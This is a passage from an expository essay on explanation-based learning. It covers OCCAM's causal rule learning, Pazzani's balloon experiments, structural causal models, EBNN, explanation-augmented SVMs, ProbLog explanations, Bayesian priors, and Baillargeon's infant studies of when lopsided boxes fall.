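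In the first case, a blond teenage hostage testified and the kidnapper went to prison. In the second, the hostage was a blond infant and there was no trial. Comparing the two, OCCAM learned that a relative pays the ransom to protect the hostage. Both kidnappers were tall, brown-haired and in their thirties, but OCCAM left these features out of the rule because the explanation didn't use them. In the third case, another hostage testified, and OCCAM learned that kidnapping has a flaw, because the hostage sees the kidnapper and can identify him in court. In the fourth, the hostage was another blond infant, and again the kidnapper wasn't caught.

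OCCAM now had two coincidences to explain, the infants' age and their hair. It searched for a known way a kidnapping could fail that choosing such a victim would prevent. Infants can't testify, so it kept the age and dropped the hair. It couldn't have made this inference from the first case, because it hadn't yet learned that testimony was a problem. Nothing in that case would have triggered the search either, since the basic explanation of kidnapping works for a hostage of any age. The repetition was evidence of a possible gap in the theory. When OCCAM couldn't explain a repeated feature, such as grandmothers paying the ransom, it stored the pattern without a justification.

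*A Computational Theory of Learning Causal Relationships* (Pazzani, 1991) describes the later version of OCCAM, which has three ways to learn from an unexpected event and tries them in a fixed order.

OCCAM first tries to explain the event by chaining together causal rules it already has. Suppose someone mixes vinegar and baking soda in a bottle with a balloon over its mouth, and the balloon expands. If OCCAM's rules include that the mixture produces gas, that the gas raises the pressure, and that pressure expands balloons, it can derive the rule linking the mixing to the expansion from this one case.

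If OCCAM has no such chain, it turns to 30 patterns of causation that don't depend on the subject. For example, if an action on an object comes just before a change in that object, the action may have caused the change. Suppose John is eating a Life Saver when he touches a balloon with a pin, and the balloon bursts. The pattern fits the pin but not the Life Saver, which never touched the balloon. The pattern couldn't have been used to predict the burst, and it doesn't prove that the pin caused it. OCCAM adopts the resulting rule provisionally and deletes it if too many of its predictions fail.

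As a last resort, OCCAM uses correlation, checking what the cases with the same outcome have in common. It needs this method to learn that pressing a remote control opens a garage door. The button causes the door to open without touching it, which doesn't fit the patterns.

Pazzani illustrates the patterns with Lynn, a girl of almost four. Lynn saw Mike blow up a red balloon and let the air out, and then she blew it up herself. She couldn't inflate a new green one, and concluded that she could only inflate red ones. Then Mike blew up a green balloon and let the air out, and she was able to inflate it too. That one example corrected her guess about color, and she next handed Mike a new blue balloon to start for her. OCCAM's patterns produce the same three guesses in order of complexity: the action always works, it works on objects with a certain feature, or it works after an earlier action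 has changed the object.

The order of the three methods makes sense because a good explanation needs the fewest examples and correlation needs the most. This order also lets the program improve, since a rule it first learned slowly from correlations can become a step in a later explanation. This has a drawback, discussed below.

### The balloon experiments

Pazzani tested experimentally whether prior knowledge speeds up people's learning in the same way. In the 1991 study, 80 students at UCLA watched videotapes of someone preparing to blow up a balloon. Before blowing, the person dipped the balloon in water, put on a necklace or snapped her fingers. The balloons also varied in size and color. After each clip, the student predicted whether the balloon would inflate, then saw the result, and continued until six predictions in a row were correct. The balloons inflated only after being dipped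 for one group and only after a finger snap for another.

On average, students in the dipping group made their last error on trial 3.5, and those in the snapping group on trial 7.6. Dipping might have been more noticeable, so two control groups watched the same actions but predicted whether the clip was an "alpha", a meaningless label. Their averages were almost equal, at 5.7 for dipping and 5.9 for snapping, so dipping was easier to learn only when it could be a cause.

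Pazzani attributes the difference to a general pattern in which an earlier action on an object makes a later one succeed. But the students may also have believed specifically that water affects rubber, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition* (Pazzani, 1990) reports a study that used photographs to test more specific knowledge. 88 students at the University of California, Irvine, looked through an album. Each page showed an adult or a child either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water, and the balloon was small or large and yellow or purple. One group predicted whether the balloon would inflate, and the other predicted whether the page was an "alpha". The two groups' instructions differed in one line. For half of each group, the correct rule was "the balloon is small and yellow". For the other half, it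 was "the person is an adult or is stretching the balloon", which fits what people know about balloons. Students stopped after six correct predictions in a row or 50 pages.

The table gives the average trial of the last error, along with results for POSTHOC, a program that Pazzani wrote to model the students:

| Correct rule | What to predict | Students | POSTHOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | Alpha | 18.0 | 6.9 |
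| Small and yellow | Inflates | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Adult or stretching | Alpha | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| Adult or stretching | Inflates | 9.4 | 4.0 |

People usually learn "and" rules faster than "or" rules. The alpha groups did too, but knowledge about balloons reversed the order. With the same photographs and the same correct answers, students needed 30.8 trials to learn the "or" rule when it was about alphas and 9.4 when it was about inflating balloons. Knowledge also seems to have slowed students down on the "and" rule, which was arbitrary, from 18.0 trials to 29.1, although this difference of 11.1 is just short of the 11.8 that Pazzani's test required for significance.

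The students needed about nine examples because their theory was incomplete. If they had been able to prove the rule from what they knew, they would have needed only one. They knew that adults are stronger and that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate, but not whether inflating it requires both or only one. POSTHOC has the same kind of theory, a list of factors that make the outcome easier or harder, and uses the examples to determine how the factors combine. In simulations, the same list helped it learn both "adult or stretching" and "adult and stretching". A set of strict logical rules couldn't do that, because it can't imply two different exact conditions for inflating the balloon.

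The learner must first acquire this knowledge. Pazzani cites an experiment by Ausubel and Schiff in which children predicted which side of a seesaw would fall. For some children the correct side depended on length, and for others on color. Kindergartners learned both rules in about the same number of trials (3.7 and 3.4). Sixth graders learned the length rule in 0.83 trials but needed 3.1 for color.

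### A proof is not always a causal explanation

A drop in air pressure causes both a storm and the fall of a barometer. A program given the rule "if the barometer falls, a storm is coming" can prove from one falling barometer that there will be a storm, then generalize to every barometer. The proof is valid, and in normal use the prediction is good, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm.

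Writing one small rule in two ways makes the difference easier to see. Let P be 1 if the pressure drops, B be 1 if the barometer falls, and S be 1 if a storm comes, with each being 0 otherwise. For simplicity, assume that a storm comes if and only if the pressure drops, and that an untouched barometer is always right.

```
Logical implication:   P = 1 → B = 1
Structural equation:   B := P
```

The implication rules out a drop in pressure without a fall in the barometer, so it also tells us that if the barometer hasn't fallen, the pressure hasn't dropped. The structural equation describes how B gets its value. The sign := means that the right side sets the left side, not the reverse. A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one for each variable that has causes in the model. The other equation here is S := P.

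Suppose someone glues the needle in place on a day when the pressure drops. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. In the structural model, we replace the equation B := P with B := 0 and leave everything else the same. P is still 1, so S is 1 and the storm comes. A program that has only the implication and the fact that the barometer hasn't fallen will prove that the pressure hasn't dropped and that there will be no storm.

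Probabilities don't remove the problem. If the pressure drops on one day in ten, then

P(S = 1 | B = 1) = 1, but P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.1

The chance of a storm given that the barometer has fallen by itself is different from the chance of a storm if someone pushes the needle down, which Judea Pearl's "do" notation expresses. Star (1987), in *Theory-Based Inductive Learning*, proposed replacing the proof in explanation-based learning with an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that the learner updates as results come in. This helps with uncertainty, but an arrow from the barometer to the pressure can fit the same observed frequencies as an arrow from the pressure to the barometer. The learner therefore needs another source, such as an experiment or prior knowledge, to determine the direction.

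Symbolic and causal representation are therefore different. The rule "If x is a barometer and x falls, a storm is coming" is symbolic, because its variable can stand for any barometer, but it isn't causal. The two structural equations are causal, but they describe one barometer and have no variables that stand for objects. The kidnapping schema is both symbolic and causal. Its variables can stand for any three people, and its actions have effects, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the plan. For example, the bargain would fail if the payer never got the message.

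GENESIS also labeled its links to distinguish the effects of actions from inferences. This let it generalize by keeping the condition that Fred cared about Mary and dropping the fact that he was her father, which was only evidence that he cared. A devoted friend might pay the ransom even if a father who hated his daughter would not. Requiring a rule to use easily observed features can do the opposite and replace a cause with a sign of it. The stacking rule from the previous section requires the support to be an end table, because that is easy to observe and the theory gives end tables a weight of 5. But hollowing out the table would make it lighter without changing what it is called, and the rule would still allow the same boxes to be stacked on it.

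OCCAM's order of methods carries a similar risk. If OCCAM learns a rule from a correlation, it can later use that rule as a step in an explanation, and the result will look the same as an explanation built from real causes. Its causal patterns reduce the risk, since a barometer, for example, doesn't act on the weather by touching it. But Lynn's red balloon shows that the patterns can't eliminate the risk. Bayesian models of children's causal learning treat general principles like these patterns as priors, which further evidence can outweigh.

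For a learned rule to be causal, the domain theory must distinguish rules about causes from definitions and signs. It must also specify what each change affects and which other relationships still hold when someone makes it. The explanation must connect the feature to the outcome through causes, using definitions only to redescribe them. The causal claims must also be true, which a proof can't establish. A learner that doubts a claim can change the supposed cause and see what happens, as Lynn did when she tried the second green balloon.

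## Adding a domain theory to a statistical learner

OCCAM used correlation only for events it couldn't explain. In the 1990s and 2000s, other researchers built learners that use a theory and data together on every example and rely less on the theory when it proves unreliable.

### Explanations as slopes

In *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, Mitchell and Thrun added a domain theory to a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes these numbers until the function fits the examples. An ordinary network interpolates more or less smoothly between the examples, so it needs many of them to learn a complicated function. Their explanation-based neural network (EBNN) learns more from each example by using other networks that the learner has already trained.

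Their learner was a robot that had to reach a goal. Its domain theory was a set of networks, one for each action. Each network took the robot's current state, such as its distance from the goal, and predicted the state after the action. The robot trained these networks from experience, so nobody had to write the theory by hand, but the theory could be wrong. The robot then had to learn a value function, which gives the reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state. With a good value function, it could choose the action with the highest value.

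Suppose the robot starts 4 meters from the goal, makes two moves, ends up 1 meter away and gets a reward of 0.8. EBNN does three things with this run:

1. It explains the run by predicting each step after the fact. Say the networks predict that each move halves the distance, and that the reward is 1 minus 0.2 for every meter left at the end.
2. It calculates the slope of the predicted reward for each feature of the starting state, meaning how much the reward would change if that feature changed slightly. By the chain rule of calculus, this is the product of the slopes of the successive steps. For distance, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2), or −0.05, so starting a meter farther away should cost 0.05. If the brightness of the walls doesn't affect the predictions, its slope is 0.
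3. It adjusts the value function to match both the observed reward and the calculated slopes.

An ordinary learner would get only the 0.8 from this run. EBNN also learns how much and in which direction distance affects that value, and that brightness doesn't affect it. Brightness's slope of 0 has the same effect as leaving the box's color out of the stacking proof.

The function that EBNN tries to minimize, called the loss, has a term for each kind of error:

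```
loss = Σᵢ [ (vᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + μᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ − ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ)² ]
```

- The first squared term is the error in value. Here xᵢ is the i-th observed state, vᵢ is the value that the robot observed there, and f is the value function it is learning. An ordinary network would minimize only this term.
- The second squared term is the error in slope, added up over the features. The explanation gives the slope gᵢⱼ for feature j, and ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ is the slope that f has at the moment.
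- The weight μᵢ determines how much the slopes count for this example.

*Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*, a set of course notes on Mitchell's textbook, explains that an earlier method called TangentProp used a similar loss, with slopes supplied by a person. For example, a handwritten 3 is still a 3 if it moves slightly to the left, so the slope for that shift is 0. But TangentProp gave the slopes the same weight for every example, and it had no protection against mistakes in them.

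EBNN sets the weight by checking how well the theory predicted what happened. For each step, the accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (prediction error / largest prediction error)

The weight μ for a state is the product of the accuracies of the steps from there to the end of the run. If the networks were 90% accurate at each of two steps, μ would be 0.81. Suppose f gives a value of 0.7 instead of 0.8, and a slope of +0.15 instead of −0.05. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.04, or 0.0424, and most of it comes from the slope. If the networks were only 30% accurate, μ would be 0.09 and the loss 0.0136, most of it from the value. Longer chains also get less weight, because each extra step multiplies μ by another accuracy, which is usually below 1.

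Mitchell and Thrun tested the method on a simulated robot with five actions. Four numbers described the robot's state, its distance and angle to the goal and to an obstacle, so each observed state came with four slopes as well as a value. They trained nine versions of the domain theory, using between 5 and 8,192 examples per action. For each version, they measured how often the robot succeeded from new starting positions as it gained experience over about 100 runs.

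EBNN learned faster than the same method without slopes, but its advantage shrank as the theories got weaker, until it did about as well as the learner with no theory. Mitchell and Thrun also repeated the experiment without the accuracy weighting and found that the weighting was important. The simulated world had no noise or randomness, though, and each result was an average over only three repetitions.

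In this simulation, the robot remembered all its examples instead of storing its value function in a network. It fitted a simple curve to the three nearest examples, matching both their values and their slopes. This worked better here than using a network. Mitchell and Thrun used the network version on a real robot. *An approach to learning mobile robot navigation* (1995) reports that a robot with a camera, ultrasound and laser sensors needed less than ten minutes of operation to learn, through EBNN, to reach a marked object in an office.

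These results don't count the examples used to train the theory. The best version in the simulation used 8,192 for each of five actions, or 40,960 in all. But the robot can reuse the same action networks for a new goal.

A slope is a weaker explanation than a proof. The stacking rule covers any object whose volume and density the program knows, but a slope describes only small changes around one observed state. For instance, the slope for the distance to an obstacle may be 0 when the obstacle is far away, although that distance matters a great deal when it is near. EBNN therefore helps a learner interpolate between its examples, but it gives much less reason to trust the learner far outside them. EBNN also has no variables that stand for objects, and Mitchell and Thrun listed adding them as an open problem.

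### Why DeJong wanted both logic and statistics

DeJong kept the logic but stopped treating its conclusions as certain. The 2009 talk describes MARGIE, a language program of the 1970s. Given the sentence "Othello strangled Desdemona" and asked why she died, MARGIE replied that she couldn't breathe because Othello had choked her. But given a sentence about John driving to buy groceries, programs of this kind could return only an error message about a missing symbol.

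DeJong thought the problem with such programs went deeper than the usual explanation, that they lacked people's encyclopedic knowledge. The premises of a proof may all be true in the designer's simplified world but have exceptions in the real world, as "birds fly" does. The logic can't measure how much the two worlds differ, and adding more rules of the same kind adds more exceptions. A statistical classifier guarantees less, but its training examples come from the real world, so its error rate on new examples shows how well it fits that world.

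DeJong (2006), in *Toward Robust Real-World Inference*, argues that statistical learning gives up much of what logic can express and infer. Many text classifiers of the time, for example, reduced an article to its word counts, so they couldn't distinguish "Othello strangled Desdemona" from "Desdemona strangled Othello". Today's language models do take word order into account. Logical rules can represent who did what to whom, and they can also be combined. A program can use one rule that strangling stops a person's breathing and another that a person who can't breathe dies to explain a death by strangling it has never encountered. If someone adds a rule that being underwater stops breathing, the program can explain drownings too, without needing an example.

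A statistical learner without such rules would need examples of each kind of death. In the talk, DeJong compares learning with the rules to learning brain surgery, and learning without them to inventing it. A medical student doesn't have to rediscover anatomy from successful and unsuccessful operations.

The 2006 paper therefore bases inferences on two kinds of evidence. Analytic evidence for a rule is that it follows, by valid logical steps, from an expert's description of the subject. Empirical evidence is that it agrees with observations of the real world. DeJong gave a simple algorithm that uses both and proved that it is tractable, meaning that it doesn't need an impractical amount of computation, and robust with respect to the real world. The 2009 talk describes a general version of the method:

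1. Build several plausible explanations of the training examples. The learner may use "birds fly" to explain how a bird got onto a roof, but it doesn't conclude from the rule that every bird flies.
2. Work out what each explanation implies about cases the learner hasn't seen.
3. Calculate how probable each explanation is, given the theory and the data.
4. Choose the classifier that agrees best with all the explanations, counting the more probable ones more heavily.

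In symbols, the learner picks the classifier h that minimizes

```
Σᵢ P(Eᵢ | data, theory) × disagreement(Eᵢ, h)
```

where Eᵢ is the set of labels that explanation i implies. Suppose one explanation of the falling boxes has a probability of 0.7 and implies that a new box will fall, while another has a probability of 0.3 and implies that it will stay. Predicting a fall costs 0.3 and predicting that it stays costs 0.7, so the learner predicts a fall. If later boxes make the second explanation more probable, the prediction can change. In the 1986 method, by contrast, one valid proof settled the matter.

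### Telling Chinese characters apart

DeJong's group tried this approach on handwritten Chinese characters. More than 3,000 are in common use, some differ by a single small stroke, and the most complete database the group could find had only 200 examples of each. In *Explanation-Augmented SVM*, Sun and DeJong (2005) combined explanations with a support vector machine (SVM), the type of classifier DeJong used in the scrambled-digits example.

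For their domain theory, a person described the strokes in each character and said which ones distinguished it from a similar character. For each training image, the program worked out which pixels belonged to the important strokes and made a copy, called the explained example, with all the other pixels erased. If the explanation is right, the erased pixels make no difference, so the classifier should give the original and the copy the same score.

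An SVM gives each feature a weight and looks for the boundary with the widest margin, or gap, between the two classes. (It can also use combinations of pixels as features.) Sun and DeJong's version minimizes

```
½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + Q Σᵢ δᵢ
```

Here w stands for all the feature weights, and the first term is smaller when the margin is wider. The second term penalizes training images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Only the third term is new. In it, δᵢ is how much the score of image i changes when the program erases the supposedly irrelevant pixels, and Q is the learner's confidence in the theory. The learner is an ordinary SVM when Q is 0, and the explanations dominate when Q is very large.

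The program chooses Q by cross-validation. It sets aside a fifth of the training images, learns from the rest with several values of Q, and checks which value gives the fewest errors on the images it set aside. It does this five times, with a different fifth each time.

Sun and DeJong proved that the optimization problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also proved a bound on the error rate. For an ordinary SVM, the main part of the bound grows with (R/γ)², where R is the radius of a ball that contains all the training examples and γ is the margin. With explanations and the best setting, it grows with

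((R_V + D)/γ)²

where R_V is the radius of a ball that contains the erased copies, and D measures how far the classifier departs from the explanations. If erasing pixels halves the radius and the classifier follows the explanations exactly, this part of the bound falls to a quarter. But if D is more than half of R, the bound is worse than it would be without explanations. The theory has to remove a lot and also be roughly right.

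The researchers tested 45 pairs of ten characters. The characters looked very similar in 12 pairs and had little in common in the other 33. Explanations reduced the errors on the similar pairs but made almost no difference on the others, where an ordinary SVM already did well. Training an SVM on the erased copies alone, or on copies and originals treated equally, worked less well than choosing Q from the data.

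They then gave the program two bad theories. One erased pixels at random, and the other erased exactly the pixels the expert thought important. Neither did much harm, even though the second was the opposite of the truth. Cross-validation can reduce Q when following the explanations leads to mistakes. The method also helped in almost all of 54 protein classification problems, where the theory was a rough claim that only certain known sequence patterns matter.

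*Explanation-Based Feature Construction* (Lim, Wang and DeJong, 2007) uses explanations to decide where in an image to look. The strokes that distinguish two similar characters are often small and hard to find, while long strokes near the edge of the image are easy to find but appear in both characters. According to DeJong's talk, the program fits a model of the strokes to each training image. It then picks some of the easy, shared strokes as reference points and learns where the informative part of the character usually lies relative to them. For a new image, it finds the reference strokes, cuts out a window around the informative part and classifies the character from that window.

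The shared strokes don't predict the character at all, so a learner that only measured how well each feature predicts it would have had no reason to keep them. They are useful only because the theory connects them to something that does predict it. Lim and colleagues found that the method worked particularly well on the hardest pairs, as we would expect if most of an image is a distraction.

### Explanations with probabilities

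Some learners put the uncertainty inside the theory instead. In *Probabilistic Explanation Based Learning*, Kimmig, De Raedt and Toivonen used ProbLog, a programming language in which every fact and rule has a probability of being true. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of the facts and rules it uses, if these are independent.

In their small example, two scientific papers are related if they are similar, or if the first is similar to a third paper that is related to the second. The program has two ways to prove that papers d and b are related. The direct proof uses the similarity between d and b, which has a probability of 0.9. The other proof goes through paper c and uses a rule with probability 0.8 and two similarities with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. The program generalizes the direct proof because it is more likely.

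Papers a and b have no direct link, so the program connects them through a paper similar to both. From this it learns that x may be related to y if both are similar to a third paper, and it can then rank other pairs by how well they fit this pattern. When an example had several valid proofs, the early programs had no logical basis for preferring one, but this program can choose the most likely. It can also look for the most likely explanation that several examples share.

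Kimmig and colleagues applied the method to biological databases containing genes, proteins and diseases. The program started with genes that researchers had already linked to Alzheimer's disease and searched for the most probable paths from gene to disease. One general explanation it produced goes from a gene to its protein, then to another protein that interacts with it, and then to the disease. A biologist can use such an explanation to find and rank other genes worth studying. Earlier explanation-based programs mostly made existing knowledge faster to use, whereas this one produces hypotheses that still need testing. A probable path isn't necessarily causal, because links in such databases can be based on two names often appearing together in articles.

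### How a prior combines with confirming cases

Multiplying probabilities also gives a learner a rough prior for a new rule. The child in the first section had four beliefs about boxes and support. If each is 90% likely to apply and they are independent, the whole explanation has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The learner then updates this prior as new cases come in.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the rule is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a true rule always fits, and a false one fits each new case by chance with probability q. After k confirming cases,

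odds after = odds before × (1/q)^k

If q is one half, each confirming case doubles the odds, so three cases multiply them by eight. A learner that initially gives a rule a 50% probability starts with odds of 1 to 1, which become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A learner that initially gives its rule a 0.1% probability starts with odds of 1 to 999, which the same three cases raise to only 8 to 999, or about 0.8%.

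| Probability before | After three confirming cases | Confirming cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.6% | 2 |
| 50% | 89% | 5 |
| 10% | 47% | 8 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 15 |
| 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 440 million | 36 |

The last row is for a learner that assigns equal probability to every conjunction over 20 features. The probability of the child's rule starts at 66% and reaches 94% after three cases. Two or three confirmations, the number infants seem to need, can therefore be enough for a rule with a good explanation, but not for one picked from billions of equally likely candidates.

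The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If most boxes stay on the shelf anyway, a false rule might correctly predict nine out of ten cases. Three confirmations would then raise the probability of a rule that started at 50% only to 58%. But if the learner picks cases that a false rule would predict correctly only one time in ten, three successes raise even the rule that started at 0.1% to 50%. The cases also have to be independent, and three identical boxes on the same shelf are closer to one test than to three.

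### A confident but wrong theory

If a prior reduces the number of examples a learner needs when it is right, it increases that number when it is wrong. Suppose a learner assigns a 99.9% probability to a rule that predicts success in 95% of cases, but the rule is really no better than a coin flip. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. After four successes and four failures, the learner still gives the rule a 57% chance of being true. A learner that started at 50% would be down to 0.13%. A program that treats its theory as a set of axioms effectively starts at 100%, and no number of failures can lower that probability.

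A wrong theory can also lead a learner to discard the evidence against it. If a learner stops recording color because its theory treats color as irrelevant, it can't later detect that all the boxes that broke its rule were red. Sun and DeJong's program avoids this by keeping the original images alongside the erased copies.

All these methods rely on data to protect them from a wrong domain theory. Sun and DeJong's program could overcome an upside-down theory because it could check the theory against labeled images. A learner with only one or two examples has almost nothing to check its theory against, yet that is when explanation-based learning has the most to offer.

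Even when there is data, a bad theory can pass the check. In the robot example, suppose the network for the second move always predicts that the robot will end up 1 meter from the goal. That prediction is perfect on the run from 4 meters, so EBNN gives the resulting slopes full weight. But the slope for distance is 0, so the robot learns that it doesn't matter how far away it starts. A run from 8 meters would reveal the mistake, because the robot would end up 2 meters from the goal instead of 1, but repeating the run from 4 meters wouldn't. Mitchell and Thrun acknowledged that their weighting was a heuristic and that they didn't know how generally it would work.

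## Infants learn when a lopsided object will fall

Infants have no domain theory written for them, so if they can learn a physical rule from two or three examples, either they bring some knowledge of their own or they are very quick at finding patterns. DeJong and the psychologist Renée Baillargeon tried to find out which in *Explanation-based learning in infancy* (2017), a study of 260 infants aged 11 and 12 months. They taught some infants a rule about lopsided boxes, much like the one the child learned in the first section. Other infants saw lessons altered to interfere with explanation-based learning, and they didn't learn the rule.

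### What a longer look means

Infants can't say what they expect to happen, so Jean Piaget, the first to study their physical knowledge systematically, watched what they did. Infants under eight months don't search for an object after seeing someone hide it, and Piaget concluded that they don't yet know it still exists. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, object that searching also requires planning and a well-aimed reach, so an infant might know where the object is and still fail to search for it.

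The violation-of-expectation method requires infants only to look. The experimenter shows them two events, one that fits an expectation and one that violates it. If infants look reliably longer at the violation, and control experiments rule out other reasons for the longer looking, the researchers conclude that the infants had the expectation. They often call this reaction "surprise", but they mean only heightened attention. In Wang's laboratory, for example, the infant sits on the lap of a parent, who keeps their eyes closed during the test. The infant faces a small wooden stage while observers watch the infant's eyes through peepholes.

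The method can also reveal mistaken expectations. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*, Baillargeon (2002) describes an experiment in which two-and-a-half-month-old infants watched a cylinder move behind two screens. When a short strip joined the screens at the top, the infants looked longer if the cylinder appeared in the gap below the strip, although an adult would expect to see it there. The infants seemed to treat the joined screens as one and to have a crude rule that a thing behind a screen is hidden.

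Baillargeon uses this result against a simpler theory, proposed by Bogartz and colleagues, that infants store something like videotapes of past events and look longer at whatever doesn't match. An object appearing in a gap is ordinary, so under this theory infants shouldn't look longer at it. The argument is a little weak for infants this young, who may never have seen such a screen, but it is stronger for older infants, who have seen many things fall and still make similar mistakes about boxes.

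### The rule that infants start with

Infants' expectations about support improve in a fairly regular order, which Baillargeon (2001) sets out:

| Age | Infants expect a released box to stay up if |
|---|---|
| 3 months | it touches the platform anywhere, even on the side |
| 4½ to 5½ months | it is on top of the platform |
| 6½ months | enough of its bottom rests on the platform |
| 8 months | the same, or the platform is under its middle |
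| 12½ months | enough of the whole box is over the platform |

Experience probably sets some of these ages. Adults rarely put a plate down so badly that it falls, so a young infant sees few failures. At about six months, infants learn to sit without help and begin putting things down themselves, often badly. Soon afterward they start to take the amount of contact into account. Preliminary data suggested that they are too strict at first, expecting a box to fall when half of its bottom rests on the platform but not when two-thirds does.

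By 11 months, infants expect an object to be stable if half or more of its bottom is on the support. This rule works for ordinary boxes but can fail for lopsided ones, such as an L made of seven equal blocks glued together, with four in a row along the bottom and three more stacked on one end. Suppose the L is at the edge of a table, with two of its four bottom blocks on the table. If the tall end is on the table, five of the seven blocks are over it and the L stays up. If the tall end hangs off, only two are over it and the L falls. The infants' rule predicts that the L will stay up in both cases, because half of its bottom is on the table. According to an article in Psychology Times, infants are surprised when an L-shaped box falls with its tall end hanging off, until they are about 12½ months old.

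Baillargeon and DeJong wanted to teach infants that an object is stable if half or more of the *whole object* is over the support. This rule is better than the infants' old one, but it is still an approximation, because stability depends on the position of the center of gravity. For example, three blocks could be glued into a tower at the very edge of a table, with two more attached in a row sticking out from its base. Three of the five blocks are over the table, but the whole thing tips over because the outer two have more leverage.

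### Two or three pairs of boxes

Baillargeon's 2002 chapter describes an experiment with 11-month-olds. In each event, a gloved hand put a lopsided box on a platform, with half of the box's bottom on the platform. The box stayed when its larger end was on the platform and fell when its smaller end was. The infants saw both outcomes with each of three different boxes.

The infants then saw two motionless displays of a new, L-shaped box, again with half of its bottom on the platform. In one, the larger end was on the platform, and in the other, it hung in the air, so the box should have fallen. The infants looked longer at the second display. Both displays were consistent with their old rule, so they must have learned something from the lessons. Wang reports that in the 2017 study, 11-month-olds needed three pairs of events and 12-month-olds needed only two.

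These lessons provide the contrast that starts explanation-based learning in infants, because the old rule says that both boxes will stay, but one falls.

Infants seem to get such prompts in daily life too. Before about seven months, they apparently can't see clear plastic, so they expect an object behind a clear screen to be visible because they see only an empty frame. At seven months their vision improves, and they briefly look longer when the object *is* visible, because they expect a screen to hide it. Two weeks later, 7½-month-olds again look longer when the object is missing. Baillargeon interprets this to mean that the puzzle made them search for a new rule, and they quickly found that clear screens don't hide things.

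In the second step, the infant explains the difference. Baillargeon suggests that the explanation is based on weight, like the child's in the first section. This explanation gives the infant a candidate rule for any lopsided object. In the third step, the infant checks the rule on further pairs.

This explanation assumes that infants reason about weight before their first birthday, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang and Baillargeon let 10-month-olds handle a blue cylinder and a yellow one of the same size. The infants then watched the yellow cylinder roll down a ramp and push a box a short distance. Next, the blue one hit the same box but didn't move it. Infants who had felt that the cylinders were equally light looked longer at this second event than infants who had felt that the yellow one was much heavier. For the second group, the difference in weight could explain why the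 box didn't move.

Baillargeon also proposed a more direct test. Infants would hold the lopsided boxes before the lessons, but half of the infants would get boxes secretly weighted so that the larger end was lighter. Both groups would then watch the same lessons. If only the infants with normally weighted boxes learned the rule, the difference would have to come from what they knew rather than the patterns they saw.

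Learning from two or three pairs of events doesn't by itself show that infants explain anything. The experimenter used the same box within each pair and changed only which end was on the platform. Any learner that compared the two events could find that difference at once, without knowing why it mattered. The infant still has to work out how to describe the difference. The end on the platform might be the striped end, the end nearer the hand or the larger end, and only the last description carries over to a new L-shaped box. An infant who explained the events in terms of weight would choose the right description, but so would one who tended to notice size and saw the other descriptions fail on two more boxes.

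### Blocking the steps one at a time

Baillargeon and DeJong therefore also gave infants lessons designed to make explanation-based learning fail. In one version, all the teaching events had the same outcome, which removed the trigger for learning. Nothing else in the lessons changed, but the infants didn't learn the rule.

This result fits the account, but also almost any other, because if no box ever falls, the events contain no information about which boxes fall. A statistical learner would learn nothing from them either. Baillargeon makes the stronger claim that infants compare events in search of general truths only when an unpredicted difference in outcomes prompts them, so even a million repetitions of one outcome wouldn't teach them a general rule. They can still learn particular facts by repetition. For example, 5½-month-olds who repeatedly saw a cylinder hit a toy bug noticed when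 the bug later rolled farther than usual.

Lessons that the infants couldn't explain are more informative. In the 2002 chapter's version, the experimenter reversed the outcomes, so that boxes fell with their larger end on the platform and stayed up with their smaller end on it. The pattern was as regular as before, but 11-month-olds looked about equally at the two test displays, and so did another group aged 11½ months. This also suggests that the results of the successful lessons don't simply reflect a preference for looking at a box with its large end in the air.

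Baillargeon gives two interpretations of this failure. The infants may have rejected the reversed rule because they couldn't reconcile it with what they knew about weight, or they may have already seen lopsided things fall at home, so that the new observations merely contradicted the old ones. A purely statistical learner with enough earlier data would also be slow to adopt the reversed rule after three pairs that supported it. Failing to learn the rule from only three pairs also doesn't show that the infants were unable to learn it. Pazzani's students took longer to learn a rule about balloons that made no sense to them, but they did learn it.

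The third step, confirmation, is the newest part of the account. Baillargeon's descriptions from 2002 and 2004 end once the infant has explained the difference. *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues, 2012) adds only a step in which the explanation yields a general rule. If infants adopted a rule as soon as they had explained one pair, they would not need to see more boxes. The 11-month-olds needed three pairs, as we would expect if infants check their rules, but also if they sometimes missed the point of the first pair and needed to see it again.

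### Tall objects and short covers

Wang and Baillargeon (2008) had already tried the same approach with a different rule. When someone lowers an upside-down box over an object, the box hides the object completely only if it is at least as tall as the object. Infants usually don't consider height in such events until about 12 months, but Wang and Baillargeon tried to teach nine-month-olds to do so.

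Baillargeon describes the lessons in *Infants' Physical World*. The experimenter tipped each cover forward to show that it was hollow, stood it next to a tall object so that the infant could compare their heights, and then lowered it over the object. A tall cover hid the object completely, and a short one left part of it showing. After three such pairs, with different covers each time, the infants saw a new tall object disappear completely under a new cover. They looked longer if the cover was short, even when they were tested 24 hours after the lessons.

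Three other versions of the lessons failed, and they are worth comparing with what a learner that only looked for patterns would have done:

| Change to the lessons | What it prevented | Did infants learn? | Should a pattern learner succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object was short, so every cover hid it | Noticing different outcomes | No | No |
| The cover never stood beside the object | Comparing their heights | No | No |
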